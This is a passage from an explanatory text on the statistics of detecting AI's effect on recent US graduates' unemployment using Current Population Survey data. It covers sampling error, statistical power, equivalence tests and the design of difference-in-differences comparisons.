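Here p is the unemployment rate, n is the number of person-months, and d is the design effect. The design effect is the variance (the square of the standard error) under the survey's design divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. With p = 0.07, n = 3,000 and d = 1.5, the standard error is 0.0057, or 0.57 percentage points.

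A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Across many samples, 95 per cent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For a measured rate of 7 per cent among recent graduates, the interval runs from 5.9 to 8.1 per cent. The rate for older graduates can be measured much more precisely. In an example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, a single month of interviews gave an unemployment rate of 2.8 per cent for graduates aged 25 and over, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points.

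The design effect has three main sources. Respondents have unequal weights, so a few heavily weighted people can move the rate. The sample is clustered in selected areas, and people who live near each other often face the same job market. Interviewers also return to the same addresses, which matters most when a researcher combines several months of data.

Because of the survey's rotation, 3,000 person-months can come from as few as 1,500 graduates. If everyone stayed at the same address and answered every time, 500 would give three interviews over the summer, 500 would give two and 500 would give one. A graduate who is unemployed in June is much more likely than average to be unemployed in July, so the July interview partly repeats the information from June.

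The loss depends on how strongly a person's answers are correlated from month to month. Those 3,000 interviews include 2,000 pairs from the same person, with three pairs for each graduate interviewed three times and one for each graduate interviewed twice. Repetition multiplies the variance by 1 + (2 × 2,000 / 3,000) × r, where r is the correlation between two interviews with the same person. If r is 0.375, the multiplier is 1.5, and the 3,000 interviews give as precise an estimate as 2,000 interviews with different people.

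The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives factors for converting the standard error of a one-month estimate into that of a quarterly average. The factor would be 0.58 if the three monthly samples were independent. For the number of employed Black people it is 0.86, so three months of interviews provide only about as much information as 1.35 independent months. This loss should be smaller for an unemployment rate, because unemployment spells are usually shorter than jobs.

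A design effect of 1.5 may still be too low, because it allows only for interviewing the same people in more than one month, and not for weighting or clustering. The same document gives a standard error of about 113,000 for an estimate of 4 million unemployed men in one month. A simple random sample of 105,000 people, the survey's size in 2018, would give about 97,000. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of roughly 1.4 before any months are combined. Clustering should matter less for young graduates, who are thinly spread across the sample, but their weights vary like everyone else's. A design effect of 2 would raise the standard error of the summer rate from 0.57 points to 0.66.

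The bureau's formula has the same form, but uses published parameters in place of d and n. Those parameters cover the groups in the monthly jobs report, which don't include recent graduates. A published rate isn't necessarily precise, because the bureau generally publishes a monthly rate for any group of more than 75,000 people, which at current weights is about 21 respondents.

### The smallest detectable change between two summers

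A comparison of two summers contains sampling error from both. If the samples are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.57² + 0.57²), or 0.81 points.

Researchers usually call a change statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. That requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 1.58 points. But if the true rise were 1.58 points, sampling error would push the estimate below that threshold about half the time.

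The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant change when there is a real change of a given size. A common target is 80 per cent. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors above the significance threshold of 1.96, or 2.8 standard errors in total. With a standard error of 0.81 points, the smallest detectable change is about 2.3 points. In a labour force of 3.5 million, that is about 80,000 more unemployed graduates.

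Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with the previous four years. The average of four independent summers has a quarter of the variance of one, so the standard error of the difference falls to 0.57 × √(1 + 1/4), or 0.64 points, and the smallest detectable change falls to about 1.8 points. Using more earlier summers would lower the smallest detectable change only slightly, to 1.7 points with eight and 1.6 with an unlimited number, because the sampling error in summer 2026 would remain.

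The next table gives the chance of a significant result for true rises of different sizes.

| True rise in unemployment | Compared with one earlier summer | Compared with the average of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24% | 35% |
| 1.5 points | 46% | 65% |
| 2 points | 70% | 88% |
| 3 points | 96% | Over 99% |

A one-point rise would mean about 35,000 more graduates out of work, but a comparison of two summers would miss it three times out of four. Detecting it with 80 per cent power would take about 15,300 person-months in each summer, five times as many as the survey provides. To collect that many, the CPS would need a sample of about 300,000 households, if everything else stayed the same. Returning the response rate to its 2013 level of 90 per cent would help only a little, reducing the smallest detectable change between two summers from 2.3 to 2.0 points.

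All these figures account only for sampling error. Graduate unemployment also varies from one summer to the next because of interest rates, industry slumps and other causes unrelated to AI. If the true rate typically varies by half a point around its average, the smallest detectable departure from the four-summer average would rise from 1.8 points to about 2.4.

### The national rate as a yardstick

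The national unemployment rate is far more precise because it uses everyone in the labour force, but most of its monthly changes are still too small to be statistically significant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tests changes at the 90 per cent confidence level, at which a one-month change in September 2025 had to be 0.21 points to be significant. Academic studies generally use the stricter 95 per cent level. The bureau's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate* (2026) found that only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were significant, those of February and July 2024. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) reported that the national rate fell by 0.11 points to 4.03 per cent in November 2026, about half the change needed for significance under the September 2025 threshold.

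The margin grows as unemployment rises. The bureau's *Employment Situation Technical Note* gives a margin of about 0.3 points for a monthly change when the national rate is around 6 per cent. For the graduates in the worked example, the equivalent margin for a change between two summers is 1.645 × 0.81, or 1.3 points, about six times the national figure for September 2025.

Studies of larger groups of workers can detect smaller changes than studies of graduates can. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* uses the CPS to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 per cent in occupations with no measured exposure. From the confidence interval of its main estimate, the company gave a ballpark figure of 1 percentage point for the smallest difference it could detect between the two groups' rises in unemployment. It did not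 calculate this figure for 80 per cent power, but a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group, from 3 to 6 per cent, should be easy to detect. However, neither group is a sample of recent graduates, and the exposed group includes so many older workers that a one-point effect on graduates could be too diluted to detect.

Dividing the graduates into smaller groups makes small changes even harder to detect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the CPS sample is much smaller than the records of the payroll company ADP, which limits analysis of narrow age groups by their exposure to AI. If a researcher split the 3,000 person-months into five equal groups by exposure, each would have 600, and the smallest detectable change between two summers within one group would be about 5 points, such as a rise in unemployment from 7 to 12 per cent.

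Adding a comparison group also adds noise. Suppose a researcher subtracts the change among young people without degrees from the change among graduates, and both groups have the same sample size and unemployment rate. The standard error rises from 0.81 to 1.14 points and the smallest detectable difference from 2.3 to 3.2. A large, stable group costs much less. With 15,000 person-months each summer from older graduates with 3 per cent unemployment, the smallest detectable difference would be only 2.4 points. A comparison group can also remove some of the ordinary variation between summers if both groups respond to it alike. (Errors that persist over time complicate the calculation further.)

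### Overlapping samples

The calculations so far treat each summer as a separate sample, but consecutive summers share half their addresses. The variance of the difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the estimates tend to err in the same direction. If a sample happens to include addresses with unusually high unemployment, and those addresses are still in the sample a year later, part of the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one year's estimate from the other's.

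The benefit of overlapping samples is large for a change from one month to the next. The 2018 document gives a factor of 1.10 for the change in the number of unemployed men, compared with 1.41 if the two months were independent. The benefit is probably small for graduates a year apart, because many have moved to another address, some have passed the age limit, and few of those unemployed in one summer have been unemployed ever since. A correlation of 0.1 between the two summer estimates would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.81 to 0.77 points and the smallest detectable change from 2.3 to 2.1.

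The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that users of its published standard errors can treat two samples as independent if they are at least 17 months apart. Summer 2026 therefore shares addresses with summer 2025 but not with 2022, 2023 or 2024. In a comparison of 2026 with the average of all four summers, the addresses shared with 2025 make the estimated change more precise, but those shared between neighbouring earlier summers make the average less precise. With a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring summers, the two effects almost cancel, and the smallest detectable change stays at about 1.8 points.

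Ignoring repeated interviews within a summer is a more serious mistake. A researcher who treated 3,000 person-months as 3,000 different people from a simple random sample would calculate a standard error of 0.47 points instead of 0.57. Confidence intervals would be too narrow, and a comparison of two summers with no real change between them would produce a false positive about 11 per cent of the time instead of 5.

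### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose the unemployment rate for recent graduates in summer 2026 is 0.5 points above the average of the previous four summers. With a standard error of 0.64, the difference is not significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.75 points to a rise of 1.75. The data would be consistent with no change, but also with a rise from 7 to 8.75 per cent, which would mean a quarter more graduates out of work. Headline writers tend to report such a result as "AI has not raised unemployment", but the data cannot establish that.

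The actual estimates are similar in size. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) gives Fairlie and Wu's summer rates as 6.3 per cent in 2022, 7.8 per cent in 2024 and 7.3 per cent in 2026. Under the assumptions used here, the one-point difference between 2022 and 2026 is only 1.2 standard errors.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, applied this reasoning to studies that had found no clear fall in employment. They re-estimated two CPS comparisons of occupations, one by the Budget Lab at Yale and one by the economist Bharat Chandar. They then checked whether the confidence intervals could exclude an extreme case in which employers cut employment by the full amount of time that workers saved with AI.

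In the surveys that Meng and Chen used, each hour of work with AI saved about 0.36 hours. If people in an occupation did 10 per cent of their work with AI, the extreme case would reduce employment there by about 3.5 per cent. Neither the Budget Lab comparison nor Chandar's could exclude the extreme case, because the Budget Lab interval included responses of up to 0.39 per hour, against a benchmark of 0.36, and Chandar's included responses of up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35.

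AI's effect on employment was hard to detect partly because people were still using AI for a small part of their work. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI. At 5 per cent, even the extreme case would lower employment by only 1.8 per cent on average, which a survey of this size can easily miss.

The 0.39 limit is close enough to the benchmark that different assumptions could reverse the conclusion. Meng and Chen assume that every occupation responds to AI use in the same way, and they concede they chose the calibration after seeing the employment results. Their calculation shows that the CPS estimates are consistent with displacement on this scale, but not that it has happened.

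### Significant results from weak tests

Low power also tends to make statistically significant estimates too large. Suppose AI has raised graduate unemployment by 1 percentage point, and many researchers each compare two independent summer samples. Only estimated rises above 1.58 points will be significant, so every researcher who reports a significant rise will exaggerate it by at least 58 per cent. These significant estimates will average about 2.1 points, roughly double the true rise. If journals and newspapers give more attention to significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated estimates.

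The main regression in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) relates employment growth within countries to an index of relative AI hiring. Employment growth was about 0.47 percentage points lower per year for each increase of one standard deviation in the index. The p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no relationship, was 0.041 or 0.061 depending on how the software counted degrees of freedom. The result was therefore significant at the 5 per cent level under only one of the two conventions.

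The smallest effect this regression could detect with 80 per cent power was between 0.70 and 2.13 points, depending on how much independent information the data contained. Even 0.70 points was larger than any documented employment effect the paper found for earlier waves of automation. If AI's effect was of similar size to those, the regression had little chance of detecting it, and a statistically significant estimate would probably have overstated it. The paper also argues that the coefficient could be positive or negative even if AI displaced no workers, so more data alone would not establish what the relationship means.

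Significance tests also do not account for errors from sources other than sampling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of labour force participation, which fell by 0.62 points in the year to March 2026, more than the 0.36 points needed for significance. But 0.4 points of the fall came from the annual update to the population estimates used in weighting. Without the update, participation fell by 0.22 points, which was not significant.

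### Testing for the absence of a large effect

A researcher who wants evidence that AI has not had a large effect can test for that directly. An equivalence test begins with a limit that separates large changes from small ones, say 2 percentage points. The researcher then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval, and concludes that the change is smaller than the limit only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points. (The 90 per cent interval corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of error, because the method tests each limit separately.)

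With four earlier summers and a standard error of 0.64, the interval extends 1.05 points on each side of the estimate. An estimated rise of 0.5 points would give an interval from −0.55 to 1.55, which supports the conclusion that unemployment changed by less than 2 points. An estimated rise of 1.2 points would not support that conclusion, because the interval would extend to 2.25. That rise would also not be statistically significant at the usual level, so the researcher could conclude neither that unemployment had risen nor that any rise was less than 2 points.

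If the true unemployment rate had not changed, this test would rule out a two-point change about 86 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent with only one earlier summer for comparison. One summer of the CPS can therefore provide evidence against a very large effect on graduates. It cannot provide evidence against a one-point effect, because the test's interval is 2.1 points wide and would have to fit between −1 and +1 point.

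Researchers must decide what counts as a small change before they see the results. Otherwise they can see an interval that reaches 1.55 points and decide that anything below 1.6 is small. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* fixed its benchmark in advance for this reason, whereas Meng and Chen warn readers that they did not fix theirs in advance.

### More interviews or a narrower window

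Researchers can increase the sample by adding months, ages or years. Each reduces the standard error but can also add people whom AI has not affected, which reduces the average effect. The third column of the table below applies if the effect is the same for everyone added. The fourth applies if the effect reaches only graduates aged 22 to 25 in summer 2026, and gives the smallest rise among them that the design could detect.

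| Comparison | Person-months in the later period | Smallest detectable rise if everyone added is affected | Smallest detectable rise if only 22- to 25-year-olds in summer 2026 are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summer with another | 3,000 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| One summer with the average of four | 3,000 | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Ages 22 to 27 in one summer with another | 4,500 | 1.8 points | 2.8 points |
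| Two summers with two earlier ones | 6,000 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Twelve months with another twelve | 12,000 | 1.2 points | 4.7 points |

The last row assumes an average unemployment rate of 5.5 per cent over the year, because graduate unemployment is lower outside summer. It also assumes a design effect of 2, because more of the interviews are repeats. The other rows use the original unemployment rate of 7 per cent and design effect of 1.5.

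Pooling twelve months is the strongest design in the table for detecting an effect that lasts all year, but the weakest for detecting one that appears only in summer. It suits the Economic Policy Institute's broad question about how young graduates are doing, but not a study of their first months after graduation. The October 2025 data are missing, but losing one month in twelve increases the standard error by only about 4 per cent.

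Wider age bands, such as the one Waldron and the New York Fed use, involve the same compromise. Adding ages 26 and 27 increases the sample by half, but it improves the test only if the effect on those graduates is at least 45 per cent as large as the effect on younger ones. Pooling twelve months of data helps only if the effect in the other nine months is at least a little over a third as large as in summer. Both conditions could hold if AI makes employers less willing to hire anyone with under five years' experience, but neither is likely to hold if AI mainly makes it harder to get a first job.

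By the same reasoning, even 22 to 25 may be too wide an age band. If AI affects only 22-year-olds, and they make up a quarter of the group, their unemployment rate would have to rise by 9 points before the rise was detectable in the whole group. A study of 22-year-olds alone would have only 750 person-months each summer, but it could detect a rise of about 5.8 points, even if new graduates' unemployment started at 12 per cent, which makes their rate noisier. A one-year band would include some people of the wrong age and miss some of the right age, because the Census Bureau has altered some respondents' ages in the public files since 2011 to protect their identity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the resulting differences to be well within sampling error, and a four-year band would be less affected because a smaller share of its people are near its edges.

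Pooling years works well for the period before AI could have had an effect, but the researcher has to decide when that period ended. Fairlie and Wu argue that 2026 may be the first summer when firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates measurably. If they are right, combining 2025 with 2026 would halve the estimated effect. Extending the comparison period back before 2022 would make the comparison more precise but of little use, because it would add summers when the pandemic had disrupted the job market.

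A moving average makes a chart easier to read but adds no information. Each three-month average shares two of its months with the next, so one unusual month raises or lowers three readings in a row. Three high readings may therefore look like a trend when all three are high because of the same month's interviews. The three-month average ending in August covers the same months as Fairlie and Wu's summer window.

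Researchers can also add covariates, which are characteristics such as age, sex and state that help to predict who is unemployed. These improve precision only as far as they explain differences between individuals, and the survey does not record most of what determines whether a graduate has a job. If covariates explained 5 per cent of the variation, the smallest detectable change between two summers would fall from 2.26 to 2.20 points. Covariates are more useful for correcting for changes in the make-up of the sample, for example if one summer happened to include more 22-year-olds. Adjusting for occupation is riskier, because AI may change which occupations graduates enter, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect. Graduates who have never worked also have no occupation to adjust for.

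Waiting is the only way to add data without widening the group or the season. If the effect lasts, comparing the average of summers 2026 and 2027 with the average of the previous four summers could detect a change as small as about 1.4 points.

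## Choosing treated and comparison groups

Even a very large sample could not separate the effect of AI on graduate unemployment from the effect of interest rates or a general hiring slowdown. Researchers try to separate them by comparing recent graduates (the treated group) with people who faced the same economy but less of a threat from AI (the comparison group). They subtract the change in the comparison group's unemployment rate from the change in the graduates' rate. The result is called a difference-in-differences.

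Studies of graduates usually use older graduates or young people without degrees for comparison. The table gives invented unemployment rates for all three groups.

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent graduates | 6.0% | 7.5% | +1.5 points |
| Older graduates | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 points |
| Young people without degrees | 8.0% | 9.0% | +1.0 point |

With older graduates as the comparison group, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 − 0.5, or 1.0 percentage point. With young people without degrees, it is 1.5 − 1.0, or 0.5 points. The estimates differ because each implies a different unemployment rate for recent graduates in a 2026 without AI, 6.5 per cent in the first case and 7.0 per cent in the second. Nobody can observe that rate. (With the sample sizes assumed in the previous section, the standard errors would be about 0.8 and 1.2 points, so neither estimate would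 be statistically significant.)

### The assumptions and the regression

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions under which the subtraction gives the average effect on the treated group. The main one is parallel trends: without the treatment, both groups' average outcomes would have changed by the same amount. Recent graduates can have higher unemployment than older ones, as long as the gap would have stayed the same without AI. The method also assumes that the treatment had no effect before it began and did not spill over onto the comparison group. The spillover assumption could fail if the comparison group is workers without degrees, because a graduate who cannot find an analyst's job may take a café job that would otherwise have gone to one of them.

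Researchers usually calculate the estimate with a regression on individual records:

Y = α + θD + ζP + βDP + ε

Y is 100 if a person in the labour force is unemployed and 0 if employed, so averages of Y are percentages. D is 1 for recent graduates and 0 for the comparison group. P is 1 in summer 2026 and 0 in summer 2025. With older graduates as the comparison group, α is their unemployment rate in summer 2025, 2.0%. The initial gap between the groups, θ, is 4.0 points. The change in the comparison group, ζ, is 0.5 points, and the difference-in-differences, β, is 1.0 point. ε is the difference between a person's outcome and the average for their group and summer.

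This version does not require data on the same people in both summers, which suits the CPS because its interviewers do not follow people who move. It also lets researchers add covariates. For example, if recent graduates were concentrated in states where technology companies had cut back, a researcher could compare them with older graduates in the same states. Parallel trends would then need to hold only within each state.

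### What an event study adds

An event study replaces the single before-and-after comparison with a separate estimate for each period:

Y = α + θD + ζₜ + βₜD + ε

The subscript t stands for the summer. The researcher chooses a base summer, in which ζ and β are both zero. For every other summer, βₜ is the gap between the two groups' unemployment rates minus the gap in the base summer. The next table adds three earlier summers to the invented example.

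| Summer | Recent graduates | Older graduates | Gap | Estimate with base 2025 | Estimate with base 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.0% | 2.2% | 3.8 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 6.7% | 2.1% | 4.6 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 2025 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2026 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 5.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

The gap also grew by a full point between 2023 and 2024, so the one-point estimate for 2026 is not an unusual change in these data. Changing the base period moves every estimate by the same amount. The 2026 estimate is 1.0 points when the base is the average of the previous four summers, 1.4 when it is 2023 and 0.4 when it is 2024.

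An event study can also show an effect that changes over time. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from US states that began to allow one spouse to divorce without the other's consent. A single before-and-after estimate of the effect was −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, which was not statistically significant. The event study showed that divorce rates were about 0.3 per 1,000 higher than they would otherwise have been during the first seven years, and later about 0.4 lower. AI's effect on graduates could change in a similar way, for example if employers stopped hiring juniors and later found they had nobody to promote.

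### Points or proportions

In the invented example, unemployment rose by a quarter in both groups, from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent among older graduates and from 6.0 to 7.5 per cent among recent graduates. A researcher who expected the two rates to move in proportion would conclude that AI had no effect, although comparing the changes in percentage points gives an estimated effect of 1.0 point.

Parallel trends can rarely hold in both percentage points and proportions. If two groups start with different unemployment rates, equal changes in points are unequal changes in proportion. Both can hold only if the starting rates are the same or neither rate would have changed without AI. The table below shows how much the choice of scale matters. It includes a third scale, the odds of unemployment (unemployed people divided by employed people), which researchers use when they fit a logit model.

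| Assumed change without AI | Estimated effect, against older graduates | Estimated effect, against young people without degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of points | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Same proportion of the rate | 0 | +0.75 |
| Same proportion of the odds | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Using older graduates as the comparison group gives the larger estimate in percentage points but the smaller one on the other two scales. The choice of scale matters less when the comparison group is young people without degrees, because their starting rate of 8.0 per cent is much closer to the recent graduates' 6.0 per cent.

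In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) worked out when parallel trends holds on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. It does if treatment is as good as random, for instance. It also does for any yes-or-no outcome, such as being unemployed, if parallel trends already holds for that outcome. The yes-or-no result covers only the coding of individual answers, such as using 0 and 100 instead of 0 and 1. It doesn't cover taking the logarithm of a group's unemployment rate, so parallel trends in the rate does not imply parallel trends in its logarithm.

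The problem is worst when the economy is weakening or recovering, because young people's unemployment rate rises and falls by more points than older people's. Suppose a recession unrelated to AI raises every group's unemployment rate by half. The rate for older graduates goes from 2 to 3 per cent, and the rate for recent graduates from 6 to 9. The difference-in-differences estimate would be +2.0 percentage points, which a careless researcher would attribute to AI. In the recovery, the same calculation would give −2.0 points and could hide a real effect. If the comparison group were young people without degrees, whose rate would go from 8 to 12 per cent, the recession would produce an error of −1.0 points.

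Researchers could check which scale fits better by looking at years before AI, but Kahn-Lang and Lang (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences*, warn that this takes many earlier periods with precise estimates, which most researchers do not have. They say that proportional changes might naturally be expected for unemployment rates, but only if the historical record supports it. When different scales give different answers and there is no strong reason to prefer one scale, they advise having less confidence in any of the answers.

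They also ask researchers to explain why the two groups started at different levels, and why the same cause would not make their trends differ. This is hard to do for recent and older graduates. Older graduates have lower unemployment largely because most of them already have a job and only need to keep it, while new graduates have to find an employer who is hiring. When hiring slows but layoffs stay low, as in the period the Economic Policy Institute described, unemployment therefore rises more among recent graduates.

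### Older graduates as the comparison group

The advantage of comparing recent graduates with older ones is that both hold the same kind of qualification and often work in the same occupations and industries. If a slump in the technology sector hurt graduates in general, subtracting the change among older graduates would remove much of that effect, but it would not remove the effect of a hiring slowdown.

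AI may also have changed older graduates' job prospects. An experienced analyst who can use AI to produce a report in half the time may become more valuable to employers, even as those employers stop hiring juniors to write first drafts. If AI lowered older graduates' unemployment, their rate rose less than it would have without AI. Subtracting that small rise from the rise among recent graduates would overstate AI's harm to recent graduates.

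A difference-in-differences estimate measures AI's effect on the treated group minus its effect on the comparison group. This difference equals the effect on recent graduates only if AI did not affect the comparison group.

### Young people without degrees as the comparison group

Like recent graduates, many young people without degrees are looking for one of their first permanent jobs, and their unemployment rate is similarly sensitive to the business cycle. But they tend to work in different industries, so they do not always face the same shocks. Raderman points out that employers recently competed harder for low-paid workers, which particularly helped young people without degrees. Their improvement would make graduates look worse by comparison, even if AI had no effect. If that competition later faded, the bias would reverse.

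AI may also harm young people without degrees, many of whom work in call centres and offices. If it raised their unemployment rate, subtracting the change in their rate from the change in the graduates' rate would remove part of the harm to graduates along with the effects of the business cycle. If AI harmed both groups equally, the estimate would be zero however large the harm. Dominski and colleagues report signs of job losses among young workers without degrees and gains among graduates aged 30 to 49. *Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI* examines these findings.

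The next table uses the invented rates to show both biases together, assuming that every group's unemployment rate would have risen by 0.7 percentage points without AI.

| | Recent graduates | Older graduates | Young people without degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Summer 2026 without AI | 6.7% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Summer 2026 as observed | 7.5% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| True effect of AI | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

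AI has raised recent graduates' unemployment by 0.8 points. Comparing them with older graduates, whose unemployment fell by 0.2 points, overstates the harm as 0.8 − (−0.2), or 1.0 points. Unemployment rose by 0.3 points among young people without degrees, so using them as the comparison group gives 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.5 points, which understates the harm.

The true effect lies between the two estimates if AI did not raise older graduates' unemployment, did not lower unemployment among young people without degrees, and all three groups had parallel trends in points. The observed rates are not enough to confirm any of these conditions. For example, if unemployment would have risen by only 0.2 points in each group without AI, the same observed rates would mean that AI added 1.3 points for recent graduates, 0.3 for older graduates and 0.8 for young people without degrees. Both estimates would then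 be too low.

Fairlie and Wu use both comparison groups and find no significant relative rise against either, as *The study of graduates in summer 2026* explains. This agreement makes it less likely that a problem affecting only one comparison group, such as a boom in low-paid work, explains the result. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies, because both estimates use the same sample of recent graduates. If that sample happens to include too few unemployed people, both estimates will be too low.

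Some researchers combine the comparisons in a triple difference, which subtracts one difference-in-differences from another. Suppose the unemployment rate rose by 1.0 point more for young graduates than for older graduates, and by 0.3 points more for young people without degrees than for older people without degrees. The triple difference is 0.7 points. This removes shocks that affect all young people equally or all graduates equally, but the estimate has sampling error from four groups, and any effect of AI on the three comparison groups still biases it.

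### When the treatment began

AI reached workplaces gradually and, unlike a new law, has no effective date, so the researcher has to choose the date that ends the "before" period.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 provides a clear start date that no researcher chose to suit the results. But few employers could have replaced junior staff with it that winter. Raderman cited a Census Bureau figure showing that only 3.7 per cent of firms were using AI in September 2023. In December 2026, Fortune cited Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses were using it. An estimate that treats 2023 as fully affected would therefore understate the later effect.

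Dominski and colleagues date each generation of AI both by its release and by when people started to use it widely at work. They put widespread use of chatbots at March 2023, of reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) at January 2025, and of AI agents (which carry out multi-step tasks themselves) at January 2026. Their date for chatbots is six months before the survey that found 3.7 per cent of firms using AI. The date and the survey can both be right, since employees can use a chatbot without their firm adopting AI, but a firm that hasn't adopted AI is less likely to have reorganised its hiring around it.

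The release of ChatGPT also came at about the same time as the cutbacks at technology companies that Raderman described. In a comparison that starts then, some of the effect of those cutbacks will look like an effect of AI unless they affected the comparison group equally. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper on early-career hiring, illustrates the difficulty. Its event studies are consistent with an immediate effect on hiring after ChatGPT appeared, but its triple differences provide some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

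Employers may even have reacted to AI before they had any to use. If managers left junior posts unfilled in 2025 because they expected AI to do the work in 2026, unemployment in the base year would already include part of the effect. If this caution added 0.4 percentage points to recent graduates' 2025 unemployment rate, comparing 2026 with 2025 would understate the total effect by 0.4 points. An event study would show graduates doing worse before the official start date, but *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows that such an early divergence can come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both, and that the data alone cannot separate them.

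### The base year and the pandemic

Summer 2022 was the last summer before ChatGPT, but 2022 is an imperfect base year because the pandemic had distorted the job market. In 2020, lockdowns closed many of the restaurants and shops where young people without degrees work. A hiring boom followed in 2021 and 2022. If the boom lowered unemployment in 2022 by one percentage point more for recent graduates than for older graduates, and this effect had faded by 2026, a comparison of the two years would show a one-point relative rise for recent graduates even if AI had no effect.

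Using a later base year avoids most of the pandemic but risks including AI's effect in the baseline. Suppose AI had no effect in summer 2022, then raised graduate unemployment by 0.2 points in 2023, 0.4 in 2024, 0.6 in 2025 and 1.0 in 2026. The measured rise in 2026 would be only 0.4 points compared with 2025 alone, and 0.7 compared with the average of the four earlier summers. Fairlie and Wu use the previous four years because economists disagree about when AI use became widespread and because the pandemic makes any single base year hard to defend. Their approach is a reasonable way to test whether 2026 was unusual, but it would miss part of an effect that had been building since 2023.

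Using 2019 as the baseline avoids both problems, but it requires that the two groups' unemployment rates would have moved in parallel for seven years without AI. By Waldron's figures, young graduates' unemployment advantage over young people without degrees narrowed by about 0.11 percentage points a year between 2006 and 2019. If that trend had continued, a difference-in-differences from 2019 to 2026 would show graduate unemployment rising by about 0.75 points relative to the comparison group, even if AI had no effect.

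A placebo test can reveal some of these problems. The researcher runs the same calculation on a period when the technology could have had no effect, so any "effect" must have another cause. Dominski and colleagues did this for 2017 to 2022 and did not find the patterns they found after 2023. Their placebo period includes the pandemic, which could have hidden a problem that appeared only in ordinary years.

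### Why a few groups give weak evidence

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, tested the method on made-up laws. They took CPS data on the wages of women aged 25 to 50 from 1979 to 1999, picked 25 of the 50 states at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law in a randomly chosen year between 1985 and 1995. They then estimated the law's effect on wages, and repeated this hundreds of times with different states and years. Because the laws were made up, only about 5 per cent of the estimates should have been significant at the 5 per cent level. When they treated each woman as an independent observation, 67.5 per cent of the estimates were significant.

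Part of the reason was that women in the same state and year face the same local economy. Allowing for this reduced the false positives only to about 44 per cent. The rest came mainly from serial correlation: a state with unusually high wages one year tends to have high wages the next. If several of the chosen states happened to have high wages for a few years after the invented law, the regression treated each of those years as separate evidence that the law had worked. When the economists made the law switch on and off in random years instead, the false positives fell to 5 per cent.

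The same problem arose with employment, where 46 per cent of the invented laws appeared to have statistically significant effects. With 50 states, an uncorrected test gave false positives 49 per cent of the time over 21 years of data, 15 per cent over seven and about 5 per cent over two. But with only two years of data, the test detected a real 2 per cent effect on wages just 28 per cent of the time.

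One of their remedies is to average the years before and after the law separately, so that each state has two observations, and then adjust the test for the small number of states. This worked well with as few as ten states. A study of recent graduates and one comparison group has only two groups, so this step leaves four averages. The basic regression has four coefficients, α, θ, ζ and β, which fit those averages exactly, so no variation is left for estimating how much the gap between the groups normally varies.

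Researchers can still calculate a standard error from the individual records, but it will leave out real shocks to one group, such as a bad summer for employers who recruit on campus. Suppose such shocks typically move each group's unemployment rate by half a point, independently in each group and summer. They would add an error of about 1.0 point to the difference-in-differences, more than the sampling error of 0.8 in the comparison with older graduates. A researcher who allowed only for sampling error would find a significant effect about 21 per cent of the time when AI had no effect, and interviewing more people would raise that percentage.

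Splitting the sample by state does not solve this. Roth and colleagues advise calculating standard errors at the level at which treatment is independently assigned, which for a state law is the state. But every recent graduate in the country belongs to the treated group in 2026. A national shock to graduate recruitment would therefore appear in all 50 states at once, and similar results across states would not be independent evidence. Studies that compare occupations have many more groups, although shocks can also affect related occupations together.

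### Tests of earlier trends

Researchers usually check for parallel trends by seeing whether the groups moved together before the treatment. In an event study, they test whether the estimates for earlier periods differ from zero. Many published studies treat a non-significant result as support for the design.

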